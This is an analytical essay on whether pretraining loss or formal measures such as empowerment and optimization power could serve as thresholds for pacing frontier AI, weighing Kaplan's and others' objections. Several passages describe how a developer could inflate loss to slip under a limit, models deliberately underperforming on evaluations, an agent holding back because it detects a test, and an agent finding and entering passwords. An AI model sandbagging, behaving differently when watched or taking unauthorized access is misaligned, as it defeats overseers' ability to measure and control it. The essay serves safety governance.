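Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The losses are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Stanciuc reports a perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity can't be less than 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, the loss.

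A language model's expected pretraining loss equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the text from the model's predictions. The same sum appears in Wentworth's account of utility as description length. In that account, an optimizer reduces the sum by changing the world to fit a model, whereas pretraining reduces it by changing the language model's predictions to fit a fixed text. Perplexity therefore measures prediction, but steering also requires a system to act on the world.

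Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods of building AI draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, perplexity tracks the source of many abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute because much of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. If a new method reaches the same loss with a quarter of the compute, a developer under a compute limit can train with the equivalent of four times as much compute as before, but one under a loss limit has to stop at the same loss.

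### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

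*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, so they aren't directly comparable with the public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

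A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for a limit, which is supposed to guarantee that the models it allows are not too capable.

A limit on loss could miss a lot of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would probably slow progress more now than it would have then.

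In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a given perplexity, scores on the public Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the same ratio held for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent of the original rate. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would hold there, particularly if a limit left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

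Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily evade the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

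A developer could also use a subtler trick, training a model to give half its probability at every step to a symbol that never occurs in the test text. This halves the probability of every real token, so the loss rises by exactly 1 bit per token. Deleting the symbol and rescaling the other probabilities restores the original model. An auditor who could inspect the model would probably catch this, but might not notice training data chosen to make the model slightly worse at predicting the test text.

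A limit on pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and that it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing losses between labs is also difficult, but this problem looks easier to solve. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that loss varies with the test text and with how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, equivalent to 800 bits. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses are 0.8 and 1 bit per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference. Ivanov made a similar correction and found that the results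 hardly depended on whether the text was web pages, code or a mixture of other material. Labs would still need to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data.

Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity and other measurements, so some of these criticisms apply to a simpler proposal than his. Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Third-party auditors inside the labs would check the results. Lorica similarly argues that the share of development work AI does, and how well people can monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

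Kaplan's alternatives are closer to what people worry about, but their scores, like perplexity, can be deliberately made worse. Developers normally want high scores, so test designers have mostly guarded against inflated ones. A limit gives developers a reason to want low scores. A model that deliberately gets some questions wrong could meet a limit based on the Epoch index as easily as a model with a spoiled loss could meet one based on perplexity.

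It is also unclear how much harm a model with a given loss could do. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. Loss also doesn't reflect what a model has access to. A model could do far more damage with the passwords to a company's systems than if it could only answer questions, but its pretraining loss would be the same.

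### What would a better threshold need?

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list what a limit on compute for improving AI would require. It should still slow progress if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. A threshold for steering would need similar properties, along with some that are specific to the formal measures:

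- The evaluator can fix the outcome space and, if the measure uses one, the default distribution before the test.
- A score means the same thing in different environments.
- Evaluators can calculate the score with the access they have.
- Neither the developer nor the system can easily lower the score without reducing the system's real influence.
- A higher score indicates a greater potential for harm.

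None of the formal measures has all five properties.

| Measure | Outcomes and default | Comparable between environments | Evaluators can calculate it | Hard to game | Linked to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Fixable in a test | No | In a test | No | Through the ranking |
| Requisite variety | Fixable for known disturbances | No | For a short list | No | Through the acceptable outcomes |
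| Limits on control | Fixable for simple systems | Data rates only | For simple systems | Mostly | No |
| Empowerment | Needs no default | No | In small environments | If the evaluator has a good model | No |
| Effective empowerment | Needs no default | No | Roughly, from recordings | No | No |
| Causal path entropy | Needs a reference in continuous time | No | In small environments | No | No |
| Attainment power | Needs a list of goals, but no default | With the same list | By testing each goal | No | Through the goals and weights |
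| Goal-directedness | Uses random choice as the default | Everitt's ratio, roughly | In a test | No | No |

A test environment makes it much easier to set the default. The evaluator can run the environment many times without the agent, or with a simple agent in its place, and record what happens. Nobody can rerun an economy or an election this way. Empowerment doesn't need a default because it compares an agent's actions with one another, but the evaluator still has to choose the outcomes and the horizon.

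Making scores comparable across environments is harder. Ten bits in a simulated shop and ten bits in a simulated bank describe different sets of outcomes, and there is no way to convert one into the other. A regulator could require every developer to use the same environment, as with crash tests for cars, but the threshold would then apply only to that environment. Data rates are an exception, because a task that needs 16 bits of information a second needs them wherever it takes place, but they measure the difficulty of the task rather than the power of whoever does it.

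Even a measure that is easy to calculate may be hard for outsiders to check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such access would help with measures that need recordings or internal data, but not with those that need a complete model of the outside world.

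Most of the measures are easy to game because they depend on how a system behaves in the test. An agent can lower its optimization power by settling for a mediocre result, and its effective empowerment by always doing the same thing. A developer can lower the score for requisite variety by counting several behaviours as one. The information a task requires is harder to misreport because it depends on the task, not on the agent's behaviour.

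Some of these measures can reflect harm, but only if the evaluator specifies which outcomes are harmful. For example, if the evaluator ranks outcomes from least to most harmful, Yudkowsky's score measures how unlikely it would have been, by default, to get a result at least as harmful as the one that occurred.

### Three bits over a room, three bits over a power grid

Suppose one AI system can put a room in any of eight temperature bands, and another can put a city's power grid in any of eight states, from full supply to complete blackout. If every action is reliable, both systems have an empowerment of 3 bits, even if the worst temperature costs the occupant £50 and a blackout costs the city £500 million. An empowerment threshold would therefore allow both systems or stop both, and one low enough to stop the grid system would also stop every other thermostat with eight reliable settings.

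One might multiply the bits by the cost of the worst outcome. The room then scores 150 and the grid 1.5 billion, which seems more reasonable, but the scores differ only because the costs do. The product also ranks some systems badly. A third system that can only turn the entire grid on or off has 1 bit and scores 500 million, a third as much as the grid system with eight settings, although it can cause the same blackout.

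Another approach is to leave harmless distinctions out of the outcome space. Suppose the evaluator records only whether a catastrophe happens. By default its probability is one in a million, and a system raises it to one in a thousand. The divergence is

0.001 × log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 × log₂ (0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00997 − 0.00144 ≈ 0.0085 bits

A thermostat that always keeps the temperature in the same one of eight equally likely bands scores 3 bits, about 350 times as much. A regulator could set a much lower limit for catastrophes than for temperatures, but limiting the probability of a catastrophe directly would be simpler.

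If the stakes vary by degree, the natural quantity to measure is how much expected harm a system could add. This is a form of expected utility, the measure that remained after MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel imposed their six requirements on measures of optimization. Evaluators could still ask how a system caused the harm, or how unlikely the harm was by default, but they would also have to decide how bad each outcome is, because bits don't measure that.

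### A system that holds back

Suppose an agent has access to a switch that cuts off a hospital's electricity, and it uses the switch in one session out of 10,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that it won't use the switch in 1,000 test sessions, so all the measures of exercised influence would probably be zero for that switch. Even with unlimited data, its effective empowerment over the electricity would be at most 0.0015 bits per session. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, because it could cut off the electricity in any session.

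The agent might leave the switch alone because nobody has asked it to cut the power, because it cares about the patients, or because it has worked out that it is being tested. The recordings would be the same in all three cases, even though the implications for safety are very different.

An evaluator can ask or train the agent to use its influence, instead of waiting for it to do so. If the agent can then reliably bring about any of eight outcomes on request, its empowerment over those outcomes is at least 3 bits. Failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because the agent may have underperformed deliberately or the evaluator may not have thought of the right request. Like pretraining loss, the test therefore gives only a lower bound, but showing that an agent is below a limit requires an upper bound.

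Limiting what an agent can send puts an upper bound on its empowerment. An agent that can only approve or reject an application has at most 1 bit per decision, whatever happens afterwards. This works for narrow interfaces, but a 500-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits. That bound is the same for a weak chatbot and a strong one, and it is thousands of times what an agent needs to operate a single switch.

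To get a tighter bound, evaluators would need to know what would happen after every possible output. They can build copies of websites and may be able to simulate a power grid's electrical behaviour, but they would also have to predict whether an engineer would notice and reverse a strange command, or whether an employee would believe a false message and pass on a password. To measure influence on people's opinions, researchers have needed randomized trials with thousands of participants, and those trials measured what particular systems did under particular instructions, not the most they could have done.

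The agent's access can also change after the evaluation. If a company connects it to a payment system, the agent's empowerment may rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed. A certificate based on empowerment would therefore have to cover the model together with its tools and permissions, and would need renewing when any of them changed.

### Comparing agents in one environment

Many of these objections matter less if nobody tries to set a universal threshold. When two agents are scored on the same outcomes, with the same ranking and default, the evaluator's choices affect both scores, and the comparison can still be informative.

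Suppose an evaluator runs a simple baseline agent 10,000 times in a copy of an online shop, and ranks the results by how much money ends up in an account that the agent was told not to use. A new agent gets a result that only 20 of the baseline runs matched or beat, so its optimization power is log₂(10,000/20), or about 9 bits. If no baseline run matches or beats the next version's result, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the baseline agent's chance of doing as well is below about 3 in 10,000, which puts the next version's optimization power at 11.7 bits or more. To show a higher minimum, the evaluator would need twice as many baseline runs for each extra bit.

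The score is useful here because the ranking describes a specific harm and the baseline is an explicit default. But the evaluator should also report the amount of money, because the bits don't show whether it was £5 or £5 million.

### Flagging sudden gains in access

Effective empowerment might help a monitor notice when an agent gains new access, as GPT-4o did when it found and entered the passwords. The monitor would track only changes in the estimate, so a constant error would matter less than it would for an absolute threshold.

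False alarms could still make a monitor based on empowerment estimates impractical. Suppose one step in 10,000 gives an agent important new access, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those steps but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Only about one flag in 112 would be correct. For about half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to reduce false alarms to one step in 10,000. Nobody has shown that an empowerment estimate can do this.

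If the access comes from a password or a permission, an ordinary security log can record it more reliably than an estimate of effective empowerment can. The estimate would be more useful if an agent gained influence another way, such as by finding a colleague who carries out its requests without checking them. If the estimate rose, someone could review the recordings, even if the increase wasn't strong enough evidence to stop the agent automatically.

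### Tracking people's power

OpenAI proposes that AI should "maximize human empowerment". In context, empowerment means something broader than channel capacity, and a limit on perplexity wouldn't measure it. Two models with equal perplexity might leave people with very different amounts of control, depending on what companies let the models decide.

For a particular service, the success rate and the floor on goal revelation can show whether users still get what they ask for. Suppose a council replaces a housing form with an AI agent, and the share of applicants who get the type of home they requested falls from 60 to 40 per cent while the supply of homes stays the same. This would be evidence that applicants have less power over the result, however capable the agent is. The council would need to keep the list of goals fixed, because a success rate can also fall when people start making harder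 requests.

Unlike a threshold for the agent's power, this use needs only a lower bound, and the evaluator can ask users what they wanted instead of inferring it. The company running the service could still influence the answers or choose easy goals, so someone else should write the list of goals.

### Checking an overseer's capacity

Anthropic proposes to report how well people can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, how much AI research is done by AI, and how the company allocates compute. Requisite variety could add a minimum standard to this kind of report.

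Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each send 30 consequential requests an hour to human reviewers, and a careful review takes three minutes. One person can handle 20 requests an hour, so the company needs 300 reviewers for all 6,000. If it has 30, they can carefully review at most a tenth of the requests, and software has to handle the rest.

Oversight depends on the range of responses available to reviewers as well as the number of reviewers. If four kinds of problem need four different responses, such as stopping the agent, revoking its access, undoing its work or warning a customer, a reviewer who can only approve or reject requests can't deal with all of them. Ashby's law can therefore show that an oversight arrangement is inadequate, but not that it is good enough. A regulator could reasonably require a company to pass this check first.

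### The case for ordinary task tests

Task tests already satisfy more of the conditions for a threshold than the formal measures do. Some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and test for them, according to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

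In an uplift study, the outcome is success at a dangerous task, the default is how often novices succeed without the model, and the link to harm is explicit. If success rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the 20-point increase is easy to interpret. Expressing the same change as a divergence of 0.22 bits gives a regulator no more useful information. Evaluators also don't need to convert scores between environments, because they can set separate thresholds for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

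Models can deliberately underperform on task tests, and the tests can become too easy for capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. But models can also deliberately underperform on the formal measures, which still need environments hard enough to distinguish one strong agent from another.

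The best defense of the formal measures is that task tests miss goals nobody thought to test. An environment with ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether a file exists or a payment has gone through, has 1,024 possible states. If a goal is any set of these states, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals, too many to test one by one.

A limit on empowerment covers all the goals at once, a guarantee that no collection of task tests provides. If an agent's empowerment over the 1,024 combinations is zero, its choice of actions can't change the probability of any goal. If it is at most 0.01 bits, a standard inequality implies that switching action sequences can't change the probability of any goal by more than about 12 percentage points.

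The guarantee is hard to use for serious harms, where a change of 12 percentage points would be far too much. The inequality guarantees that no goal's probability could change by more than 0.1 percentage points only if empowerment is below about 0.0000007 bits. An estimate from recordings can't establish that empowerment is this low, partly because EELMA's errors have reached a tenth of a bit or more, and partly because effective empowerment depends on what the agent chose to do. The evaluator would instead need an accurate model of the environment. Even then, any agent useful enough to deploy would almost certainly exceed the limit.

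The guarantee also applies only to the ten variables on the list. If the agent can send emails and none of the variables records them, its influence through email doesn't count. An evaluator can therefore use a general measure to find unexpected goals, but only among the things they record.

Within those limits, an evaluator can use the two approaches together. Suppose an agent's task is to summarize documents, but an estimate of effective empowerment shows that its actions strongly predict changes in a shared calendar. The evaluator can check the recordings, then block some of the agent's actions at random to see whether they cause the changes. If they do, a task test can show whether the agent could use the calendar to do harm, for example by cancelling a safety inspection.
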